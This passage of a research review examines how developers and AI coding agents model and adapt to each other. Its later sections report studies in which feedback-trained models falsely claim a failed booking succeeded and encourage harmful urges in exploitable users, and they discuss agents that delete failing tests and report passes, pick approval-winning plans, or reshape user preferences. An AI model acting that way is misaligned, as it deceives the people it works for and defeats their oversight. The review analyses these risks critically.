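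best action = the one that maximises P_observer(true goal | action)

For instance, a robot arm reaching for the left of two cups could take the shortest path, which might pass close to both. A path that bends left is longer but shows an observer sooner which cup the robot is reaching for. Choosing a path for what it shows an observer resembles the way a speaker chooses words in the Rational Speech Acts model.

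The coding agent can often show what it intends with almost no extra work. If it plans to repair the export feature, it could start by editing the test file, which is consistent with both repair and deletion, or the export code, which is consistent only with repair. An observer who thought repair and deletion equally likely would still think so after seeing the agent edit the test file, but would be certain of repair after seeing it edit the export code. Starting with the export code therefore lets a developer who wanted deletion stop the agent before it has done much work.

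The right signal depends on what this developer already believes. A developer who believes the agent deletes whatever it cannot fix may see any change to a test file as the start of another deletion. The agent could then write "I am changing the expected date format in this test and keeping the test itself". In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a broader version of this, in which a language model uses its picture of what the user knows and misunderstands to help them understand the model. The paper argues for the idea with hypothetical examples and warns that such conversations may miss important behaviour, which makes them a poor safeguard against a model that may be deceptive.

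Explicit wording is useful even when the other party is good at drawing inferences. Naszádi and colleagues simulated speakers who described one of five pictures. Speakers who planned for a literal listener used an average of 1.24 words, and those who planned for a more sophisticated one used 1.09. Both kinds of listener chose the right picture about 85.5 per cent of the time with the longer descriptions. With the shorter ones, the literal listener was right 80.5 per cent of the time and the sophisticated listener 81.2 per cent. The listeners had learned the words imperfectly, and the extra detail made up for some of their mistakes. The vocabulary was tiny, but the result favours writing "fix" rather than "clean up", even to an agent that reasons well about hints.

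### How deeply people reason

A common objection to these models is that people rarely reason many levels deep. Psychologists test this with reference games, in which a listener works out which of several objects a short description refers to. In simple trials, the listener only needs to consider what else a truthful speaker could have said. In complex trials, the listener must also consider how that speaker expected to be understood. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that people new to these games show no particularly robust tendency to reason this deeply. In one experiment with 51 people, listeners chose the intended object in 77 per cent of simple trials and 57 per cent of complex ones.

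People may reason even less than these scores suggest. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) argues that researchers should ask participants how they reached their answers, because a correct choice can come from another strategy. The inference from "clean up" is the simple kind, since the agent only has to notice that the developer could have said "fix". But these experiments tested people as listeners, and the developer is the speaker.

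An extra level in the agent also sometimes brings no benefit. In Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez's *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (2025), people and AI partners played a medic and a firefighter who each chose a room to search in a burning building. The level-1 partner learned only from its own choices and their results, while the level-2 partner also predicted which room the person would choose. In simulations, pairing a level-1 agent with a level-2 agent worked best. In the experiment, with data from 194 people, teams scored 0.65 out of 1 with the level-1 partner and 0.64 with the level-2 partner.

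The level-2 partner had predicted the wrong room about a third of the time. When Seow and colleagues fitted its model of the person to each participant, its accuracy rose from at most 65 per cent to 80 per cent, and in later simulations it regained some of the expected advantage. The test favoured an agent that assumed a level-1 partner, because the person could not see the AI's choices. Yet that assumption still didn't help until the agent had a better model of the individual. For the coding agent, learning how this developer writes requests may help more than adding another layer of beliefs.

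One reply to the objection is to let the depth vary from person to person. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, found that a model that let depth differ between people predicted their data better than one that treated everybody alike. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, link some of the variation to logical reasoning and theory of mind. Because the Rational Speech Acts calculation can stop after any step, *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats depth as a budget that a model can infer for each person. The coding agent could give equal weight to the three kinds of speaker in the table above until it knows more. The probability of deletion would then be 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the most calculating speaker.

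The agent may not need to assume any particular depth. If its records show that this developer wrote "clean up" in four of ten requests for repair and in every request for deletion, it can put those frequencies straight into Bayes' rule:

P(delete | "clean up") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52

The calculation works whether the developer chose the words carefully or out of habit. But it requires enough past requests whose goals later became clear, and it is reliable only if the developer still writes as they did then. If the agent has since deleted something the developer wanted to keep, the developer may have stopped using "clean up" for repairs, and the old frequencies would be misleading.

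## How people and agents adjust to each other over repeated work

Researchers have studied how people and agents adjust to each other by running short experiments, in which they control what the agent does, and by analysing logs of real coding sessions. The logs cover months of work but leave the causes of any adjustment uncertain.

### An experiment in a shared kitchen

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) paired people with an agent in a game based on Overcooked. The person and the agent made burgers against the clock in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the aisles were so narrow that they could block each other. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model long since replaced by newer ones. About six times in each game, a theory-of-mind module read the history so far and wrote a short description of the partner's habits, such as a preference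 for the most urgent orders. The agent used this description to choose its actions and messages. A second version of the agent had the module switched off.

Each person played three games with each version without knowing which was which. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, which differed in who could send messages. The analysis covered 68 people, and the table gives the average of their best scores.

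| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no statistically significant difference to the scores in any condition. But it led people to agree more strongly that the agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation, and slightly more strongly that they understood the agent.

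Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages. Most people who could write to the agent sent less than one message per game, and most of those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them. The controls probably contributed, because players cooked with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send a message. A developer whose coding agent works alone for twenty minutes has time to read its messages, so this result is weak evidence that coding agents should stay silent.

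People judged whether the agent understood them mainly by its actions, especially by whether it took on tasks that complemented theirs. A developer might likewise feel understood because the agent works on the export code while they work on something else, even if the agent's notes about them are wrong.

The module may have failed to raise scores because people adapted to whichever version of the agent they played with. When Zhang and colleagues paired the agent with a fixed, rule-based partner, which could not adapt, the pair averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. But they ran only ten games with each version, and the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Using each person's best score from three games may also have hidden a benefit, since a module that prevented bad games would hardly affect the best one.

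Yin and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to study how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour, rather than test an AI's theory of mind in isolation. They also suggest that pretending an AI has a theory of mind may hinder collaboration. The experiment does not support this suggestion, because scores were low with two-way messaging whether the module was on or off.

Six short games leave little time for partners to develop shared habits. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) looked for such habits in repeated reference games, comparing pairs of people with pairs of language-model agents. The people needed 3.93 turns per correct guess over the first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session. The agents needed 2.03 throughout and did not form "conceptual pacts", the names for things that particular partners settle on. The agents had little room to get faster, since the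 people also levelled off at about two turns. The experiment did not pair people with agents, so it is only indirect evidence of how an agent adjusts to a person.

### Who works well with an AI

Some of the adjustment depends on the person's skill. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann estimate how well people work with an AI separately from how well they work alone. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

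Raw scores can't separate the two abilities. Someone who answers eight of the nine questions correctly with an AI may work well with it, or may know the subject, or may have had easy questions. The researchers therefore gave each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

P(correct alone) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

P(correct with AI) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(κ − β − γ)))

Here θ is a person's ability alone and κ is their ability with an AI. β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when an AI is available. Suppose two people both have θ = 0, so each has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 alone. If γ is −0.5 and their values of κ are 0.5 and 1.5, their chances with the AI are 73 and 88 per cent. Many people answered each question, some alone and some with an AI, so people's ability can be estimated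 separately from the questions' difficulty.

People working alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly. Working with GPT-4o raised this by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16, although Llama alone got only 39 per cent right. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. In an older dataset, 1,621 people saw an AI's advice but could not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. The tasks and systems were different, so the contrast suggests but does not prove that conversation helps.

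The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with an AI was 0.34. Three questions measure solo ability imprecisely, though, and among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. Even at the top of the uncertainty range, 0.79, solo ability would leave about 38 per cent of the variation in ability with an AI unexplained. Someone who knows that a colleague has one of these abilities therefore can't safely assume the colleague has the other.

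To find out what the second ability consists of, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score each person's messages for perspective-taking, or signs that the writer had considered what the AI knew and could do. A developer who writes "the export feature is on hold, which you can't see from the code" is doing this. People with higher scores did better with an AI, and the scores were more strongly linked to performance with an AI than to performance when working alone. The difference between the two effects was 0.65 on the model's scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 1.26, which only just excludes zero. Perspective-taking had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability could not predict. It therefore accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that part, too little for a manager to predict which of two developers will work better with an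 agent.

Changes within the same person are more informative, because a fixed trait such as long experience with chatbots cannot explain them. When someone's messages showed more perspective-taking than usual for them, the AI's responses tended to be better. But a clear message might get both a high perspective-taking score and a good response even if its writer never thought about the AI. The study controlled for length, effort and readability, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The scores are also hard to check, because the reliability of a single human rater was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

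Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to the AI, but that current models do not yet adapt to people. Their evidence is indirect. If the AI had adapted to individuals, they would expect some people to benefit on particular questions in ways that general ability and question difficulty could not predict, and they found no such pattern. However, these older models could learn little about anyone from nine unrelated quiz questions. A coding agent with months of notes on one developer has much more information to use.

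### Teaching each side about the other

If people differ in how well they understand an AI, training might help. *Towards AI-Sympathy Using Agents* (Rodriguez, Logan and Thangarajah, 2026) proposes training people to understand agents and designing agents to understand people. It defines "AI-sympathy" as a person's grasp of how an AI system processes information and where it fails. The term is adapted from "mechanical sympathy", the racing driver Jackie Stewart's name for driving with a feel for how the car works. "Human-sympathy" is the system's ability to model people's limits, goals and likely misunderstandings. The paper adds "self-sympathy", the system's knowledge of its own abilities, because an agent must be able to identify its own weaknesses to teach people how to use it.

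Their example is a drone that helps a rescue team search a collapsed building:

1. The drone warns the team that dust has made its object detection unreliable, and the team tells it to look for survivors before mapping the structure.
2. The drone adapts its search to the team's stress and changing priorities, and teaches them to interpret its signals of uncertainty.
3. The drone proposes an evacuation plan but leaves ethical choices, such as which of two risky routes to take, to people.
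4. Over many missions, the team and the drone develop a rescue tactic that nobody designed.

In the developer's case, the first stage might be that the agent admits it cannot tell an abandoned feature from one on hold, so the developer mentions the feature's status in the request. The proposal includes no experiment. The findings on perspective-taking give it some support, but nobody in that study received training, so it is unknown whether teaching people to think about the AI's knowledge would improve their results. The proposal also depends on the agent describing itself accurately, and some players in the kitchen experiment noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how people come to trust agents far more than how an agent should judge when to rely on a person.

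### Months of work with coding agents

The kitchen experiment took each person about 20 minutes, whereas some people have used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Among those with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is everything the agent does between a message from the person and its next stop), compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions.

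In Anthropic's interpretation, people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a developer might approve every command for the first few weeks, then let the agent work alone and stop it only if, say, a test file disappears.

These figures could have other explanations. Manual approval was then the default, so any change people made was a move away from it. Some may have been tired of the prompts rather than confident in the agent. Others may have relied on being able to undo its work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, respondents wanted agents to be reliable before giving them more autonomy, but they also wanted to be able to limit what agents could do, see what they did and undo it.

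The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop earlier. Suppose one newcomer in five always uses auto-approval, the others never do, and nobody changes their habits. If those who use it are about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40 per cent of the people who get there. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

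Experienced users might interrupt more turns only because each turn contains more actions. If a person has a constant 1 per cent chance of interrupting at each action, they will interrupt about 5 per cent of turns with five actions and nearly 9 per cent of turns with nine. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person.

The agent can also stop the work itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Kostov's repost of a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Claude classified 35 per cent of the agent's stops as offering a choice between approaches and 13 per cent as seeking to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context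 (32 per cent), so the agent often went ahead without information the person could have given it.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions from real users, Claude Code, by contrast, asked for clarification in only 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns, while people interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Anthropic grouped sessions by the complexity of the task and *SWE-chat* grouped them by how much of the code the agent wrote, so the ratios of questions to interruptions are not directly comparable. Still, the agent's readiness to ask may be less general than Anthropic's headline finding suggests.

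Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. In newer data, running to 4 September, SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that people corrected, rejected or reported a failure in the agent's work in 45.7 per cent of the turns analysed. A developer who waits for the agent to finish and then writes "put those tests back" has objected as clearly as one who stops it halfway. A study that counted only interruptions, or an agent that learned only from them, would miss that objection.

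Later data on approvals will be harder to interpret because Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, so users who run without manual approval may not have chosen to. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt.

### Who decides, and who succeeds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the important decisions in each session and judged whether the person or the agent had made each one. People made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

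Planning and execution are hard to separate in the developer's case. Deleting a test file counts as execution because it is a decision about which files to change. But it also changes the definition of finished work, because the agent no longer has to make that test pass. A developer could make every decision labelled as planning and still leave the important decision about what counts as finished to the agent.

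The model also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. The agent typically took about five actions per prompt in novice sessions, compared with 12 in expert sessions. People who know more seem to delegate more per message, perhaps because they can describe a larger piece of work precisely. The kind of work also affects the number of actions. After the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the person's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-level scale added about 9 per cent more actions. That comes to about 41 per cent more from novice to expert, compared with a raw difference of 140 per cent.

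Novice sessions reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for sessions rated intermediate or above. A session counted as a verified success only if the model rated the person's aim as achieved and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the person's confirmation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. Novices were also more likely to give up. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of those rated novice failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of the others.

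The ratings of expertise and success are not independent, because a model rated both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the person asked the agent to verify, so someone who tells the agent to run the tests may get a higher expertise rating and also create the evidence for verified success. Passing tests are also weak evidence if the agent may have deleted the failing ones. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks and similar users, which makes the link between expertise and success more credible but can't remove an error that affects both ratings.

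*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. In both groups, reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, so this probably reflects a wider trend rather than growing carelessness from working with agents. The developers who used agents also tested somewhat more and wrote descriptions of their code changes that were 76.8 per cent longer, and these differences remained after comparison with the other group. Developers may write longer descriptions to explain work that an agent did, though an agent can also draft them.

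### Recording both sides

Both Anthropic studies describe the person's behaviour in detail, but neither reports what the agent's notes said about the person or whether its predictions about them improved. The logs therefore show only how the person adjusts to the agent, and even that evidence can be ambiguous. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 26.6 per cent of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use "skills", which let them share instructions for complex work. When a developer uses a colleague's skill, for example, its wording is evidence of what the colleague expects from the agent.

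A few researchers have tried to observe both sides. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied how 266 people and a language model influenced each other's opinions over several turns. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, used language models to judge whether agents in a two-player game showed five behaviours that suggest a model of the partner, such as taking the partner's perspective. The language models' judgements showed fair to substantial agreement with those of people. An agent that talks about its partner's perspective may still predict the partner badly, so researchers would need to compare its predictions with what the partner does.

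For the coding agent, a record of the whole loop would need five things from each cycle:

1. The agent's notes before it starts, and its predictions, for example that the developer wants deletion with probability 0.54 and will approve the change.
2. The developer's own prediction of what the agent will do with the request.
3. The agent's actions, and every correction, edit and interruption by the developer, including the wording of the next request.
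4. Any change the agent then makes to its notes, with the evidence for it.
5. The developer's later account of what they had wanted.

Researchers could then calculate how often each side was wrong about the other and whether those errors fell over time. One side's error rate could fall while the other's rose. If the agent wrongly notes that this developer wants every test kept, the developer soon learns to expect obsolete tests to stay and so predicts the agent better. They may also interrupt less, because the agent no longer deletes anything. In a log of approvals and interruptions, the two would appear to be working together increasingly well, even though the agent's note was still false.

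To test whether changes in one side cause changes in the other, researchers would have to vary one side at random. They could stop the agent from updating its notes for a randomly chosen half of the developers, then compare how the two groups' instructions and supervision changed. They could also replace the notes with a generic profile for a few low-stakes tasks. If the work went equally well, the agent had learned nothing useful about that developer. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* made a related check by comparing real pairs with artificial ones that had no shared history.

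Such a study would need volunteers, because the records would include private code and the agent's opinions of named people. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not read the sessions its own figures were based on. Asking developers to predict the agent's behavior might make them think harder about it and write better requests, so the researchers should ask only a randomly chosen group of them to do so.

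## Keeping the agent from flattering or steering the person it models

An agent that can predict a developer's approval can win more of it by doing better work, by showing the developer only what will please them, or by changing what the developer wants. Showing only what pleases is a form of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Changing what the developer wants is harder to judge, because a good colleague also changes people's minds.

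### A plan that wins approval

Suppose the export tests fail because of a change the developer made last month to how the program stores dates. Plan X corrects the storage, but it touches many files, and the agent has to explain that the developer's change caused the fault. Plan Y converts the dates inside the export feature, which also makes the tests pass but leaves the fault in place. X is worth 8 to the developer and Y is worth 5. The agent predicts a 0.6 chance of approval for X and 0.9 for Y.

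An agent that maximises approval picks Y, but if a rejected plan is worth nothing, X has the higher expected value, 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 compared with 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The gap widens if the agent can offer the other plan after a rejection and the first answer doesn't affect the second. Offering X first is then worth 4.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 = 6.6, and offering Y first is worth 4.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 8 = 4.98. Both orders end in approval 96 per cent of the time, so a reward for eventual approval gives the agent no reason to prefer the better order. With even a small penalty for a first rejection, the agent would offer Y first. An assistant that revises its drafts until it predicts a satisfied reply might discard X before the developer sees it.

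The developer approves Y, a local workaround, and the agent notes that they prefer local workarounds to changes in shared code, such as X. But the developer never compared the two plans. If the agent offers plans like Y ten times, wins approval nine times, and records each result as a choice between Y and X, the Bradley-Terry formula puts Y ahead by ln 9 (about 2.2), even though X is worth more. To be accurate, the agent would record that the developer approved Y without having seen X.

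### When the agent's actions change the preferences

Assistance games assume that θ, which stands for what the person wants, stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their θ covers the person's preferences and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome, such as beliefs and emotions. It changes along with the state of the world *s*, and both depend on what the agent does:

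P(next *s*, next θ | *s*, θ, agent's action)

"Satisfy the person's preferences" then no longer tells the agent what to do, because someone has to decide which preferences count. Suppose that once the developer has accepted one plan like Y, they come to value such plans at 9 and plans like X at 4. If the agent always offers X, their preferences stay as they were. Leaving aside rejections, the totals over ten tasks are:

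| Preferences that count | Always X | Always Y |
|---|---|---|
| Those the developer had at the start | 80 | 50 |
| Those they have at the time of each task | 80 | 86 |
| Those they have at the end | 80 | 90 |

An agent that counts current or final preferences will choose Y and change the developer. The numbers don't show whether the change is good. The developer may have learned that workarounds are easier to maintain, or may have stopped noticing the fault in the date storage. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence, with the same mathematics, can look harmful or desirable depending on the story told about it.

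Counting only the original preferences has its own problems. If someone already believes conspiracy theories when the agent learns what they want, the agent will work to keep them believing those theories. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and leaves him unhappy.

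A shorter planning horizon sometimes removes the incentive to influence people. If the agent counts current preferences over three tasks, always offering X is worth 24 and always offering Y is worth 23. Over five tasks, X is worth 40 and Y is worth 41. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person whose preferences can change once and never change back. But short horizons can also encourage influence. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the trust it would lose.

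Besides counting initial, current or final preferences, they examine five other objectives:

| What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Value by the preferences the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
| Current value, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the agent | May leave the agent with almost nothing it can do |
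| Value of the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
| Value by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| An outcome no worse than inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

The last of these rules fails in the opposite way in the developer's case. Either plan is better than nothing by both their old and new preferences, so the rule permits both and doesn't help the agent choose.

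Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows how preferences change. In practice somebody has to measure this, and Dean, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, survey the models that such measurements would need. They treat the person and the AI as two connected systems, each with an internal state that the other's output changes. In one example from the work's 2024 preprint, a viewer has an attention span *x*, and a recommender shows videos of quality *q*:

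next *x* = 0.5*x* + *q*

watch time = *q* × *x*

At a constant quality of 1, the attention span and the watch time both settle at 2. If the recommender then halves the quality, the watch time first drops to 1, a loss of half. But the attention span also shrinks, so the watch time keeps falling to 0.75, then 0.63, and eventually 0.5, a loss of three quarters. A short trial would have underestimated the harm. Similarly, if a coding agent switches to workarounds, a week of approvals could understate the harm.

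Dean and colleagues propose using such models to specify and monitor interactions, and to anticipate and control their effects on society. Most of the models they examine in detail describe recommender systems, so they are unlikely to provide a ready-made equation for how a developer's standards change.

### Profiles and memories that increase agreement

Telling a model who a person is may be enough to make it more sycophantic, even if nothing about the person changes. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.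 Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a short profile that a language model had written from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
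| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile raised agreement much more than the full conversations it was drawn from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Unrelated conversations also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so part of the effect did not depend on information about the user.

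The results were different for political explanations, which the students rated themselves. Context alone did not make the explanations match a student's views more closely. When the model had correctly inferred those views, the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, so a more accurate user model made this kind of sycophancy worse.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (October 2026) tested 14 models with better controls. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement from particular invented users, and labelled in advance whether each claim deserved agreement. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated maths and science questions lowered agreement by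 1.5 points. In this test, the increase therefore came from the match between profile and user rather than from the extra text.

The profile raised the rate in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Its effect was smaller when 32,000 tokens of conversation came between the profile and the message. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, across nine models given random user traits, personalisation increased emotional alignment with the user, while its effect on independent judgement depended on the model's role.

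Tests of memory systems show that newer models still have the problem, despite the small effect on Claude 4.6 Opus. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception or a dubious moral rule. They passed the conversations through three commercial memory systems and then asked the model a related question. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the one the user's mistake implied.

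| Model and type of question | Full conversation | Mem0 memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, science | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, moral | 5.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, moral | 1.6% | 40.2% |

Bensal and colleagues trace most of the effect to the step that extracts memories, which tends to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. If the developer says that nobody uses the export feature and the agent replies that the billing system does, the stored note may contain only the developer's claim. Mem0's results hardly changed when the assistant had argued against the user, but when the user accepted the correction, the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent.

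The same mechanism also passes on correct beliefs. When the user was right and the model initially wrong on a moral question, Mem0's memories led it to the right answer about 87 per cent of the time. The model was following the stored opinion whether or not it was true. On moral questions, it may also have treated the user's rule as a standard to apply on their behalf, which could explain why the effect was much larger than on science questions.

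Replacing Mem0's extracted memories with summaries that included both speakers reduced the moral rate from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent and slightly improved factual recall. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced the rate only to 26.5 per cent and slightly harmed recall. The summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, so they might work less well over months of use.

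A sycophantic agent can also claim to remember something the user never told it. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants do this. For example, the developer might write "as I told you, we dropped the export feature" when no such message exists, and the agent says that it remembers.

### Training on approval

Those experiments changed only the context of models that were already trained. Training on approval can teach a model to look for people it can exploit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Repeated rounds of training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

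In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned one. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. A coding agent that deletes the tests and then says they pass would also be exploiting the user's inability to see what happened.

In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Some users, called "gameable", gave high ratings to replies that encouraged these urges, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their urges, but behaved well with everyone else. The background included character traits, such as being gullible, but the result also held when the researchers did not tell the model that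 these users were gullible.

Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of users are gameable and an evaluator picks 50 users at random, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of the 50 is gameable. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no clear difference between the trained models and the original, even when all users in training had been gameable.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't test them with real users. They acknowledge that the simulated ratings were sometimes unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce when some people reward harmful replies, but not how common such people are.

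A live product showed a milder effect. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. The reward also included scores for helpfulness and safety. A small weight on predicted reactions raised the rate of real ones by 9.7 per cent. A weight three times as large raised it by 28 per cent, but helpfulness fell further. The model's tone became more bubbly, and pushing too hard for reactions produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

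*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another chatbot in production, reports a side effect that matters more for a coding agent. A model trained to predict users' thumbs-up favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early question. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The team stopped using these predictions as a direct training reward and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies. An agent trained on the developer's approval could similarly learn to guess whether the developer wants a repair or a deletion instead of asking.

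People do not always reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human judgements and found that people preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of that margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral claims, people in one collection favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly opposed it. The preference for agreement evidently depends on who is judging and what they are asked to judge.

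Automated judges can also push a model towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Across 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause this problem, a small model trained to follow the rules showed 39.9 per cent unwarranted agreement, compared with 36.9 per cent when the rules favoured the opposite value. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

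### Influencing someone on purpose

Some researchers want agents to influence people deliberately. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose an agent that tracks the person's trust, expectations and comfort, and chooses actions partly for their effect on these. The agent has to balance two rewards, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction. In their example, an agent notices a drop in trust and slows down or explains its movements to restore that trust. Similarly, after wrongly deleting three tests, the coding agent might submit smaller changes for a while, although one large change would be faster.

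In a small study, students steered a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot either competently or incompetently, as instructed. Observers who did not know which instruction the driver had received still tended to judge the robot's competence correctly (a correlation of 0.69). This supports the premise that a robot's actions affect what people think of it, but the observers' opinions changed because the robot actually performed better or worse. The study did not test whether an agent can repair trust, or whether it should try.

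The main objection is that rewarding an agent for satisfying people also rewards it for manipulating them. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that an agent might pleasantly surprise people by exceeding low expectations. An agent could earn that reward by saying a repair will take two days and then finishing it in an hour. The coding agent could restore trust by showing why each deleted test was obsolete, or by no longer mentioning deletions. Tsoi and colleagues call this problem "influential inseparability", because an agent can use the same means of influence to do good or harm.

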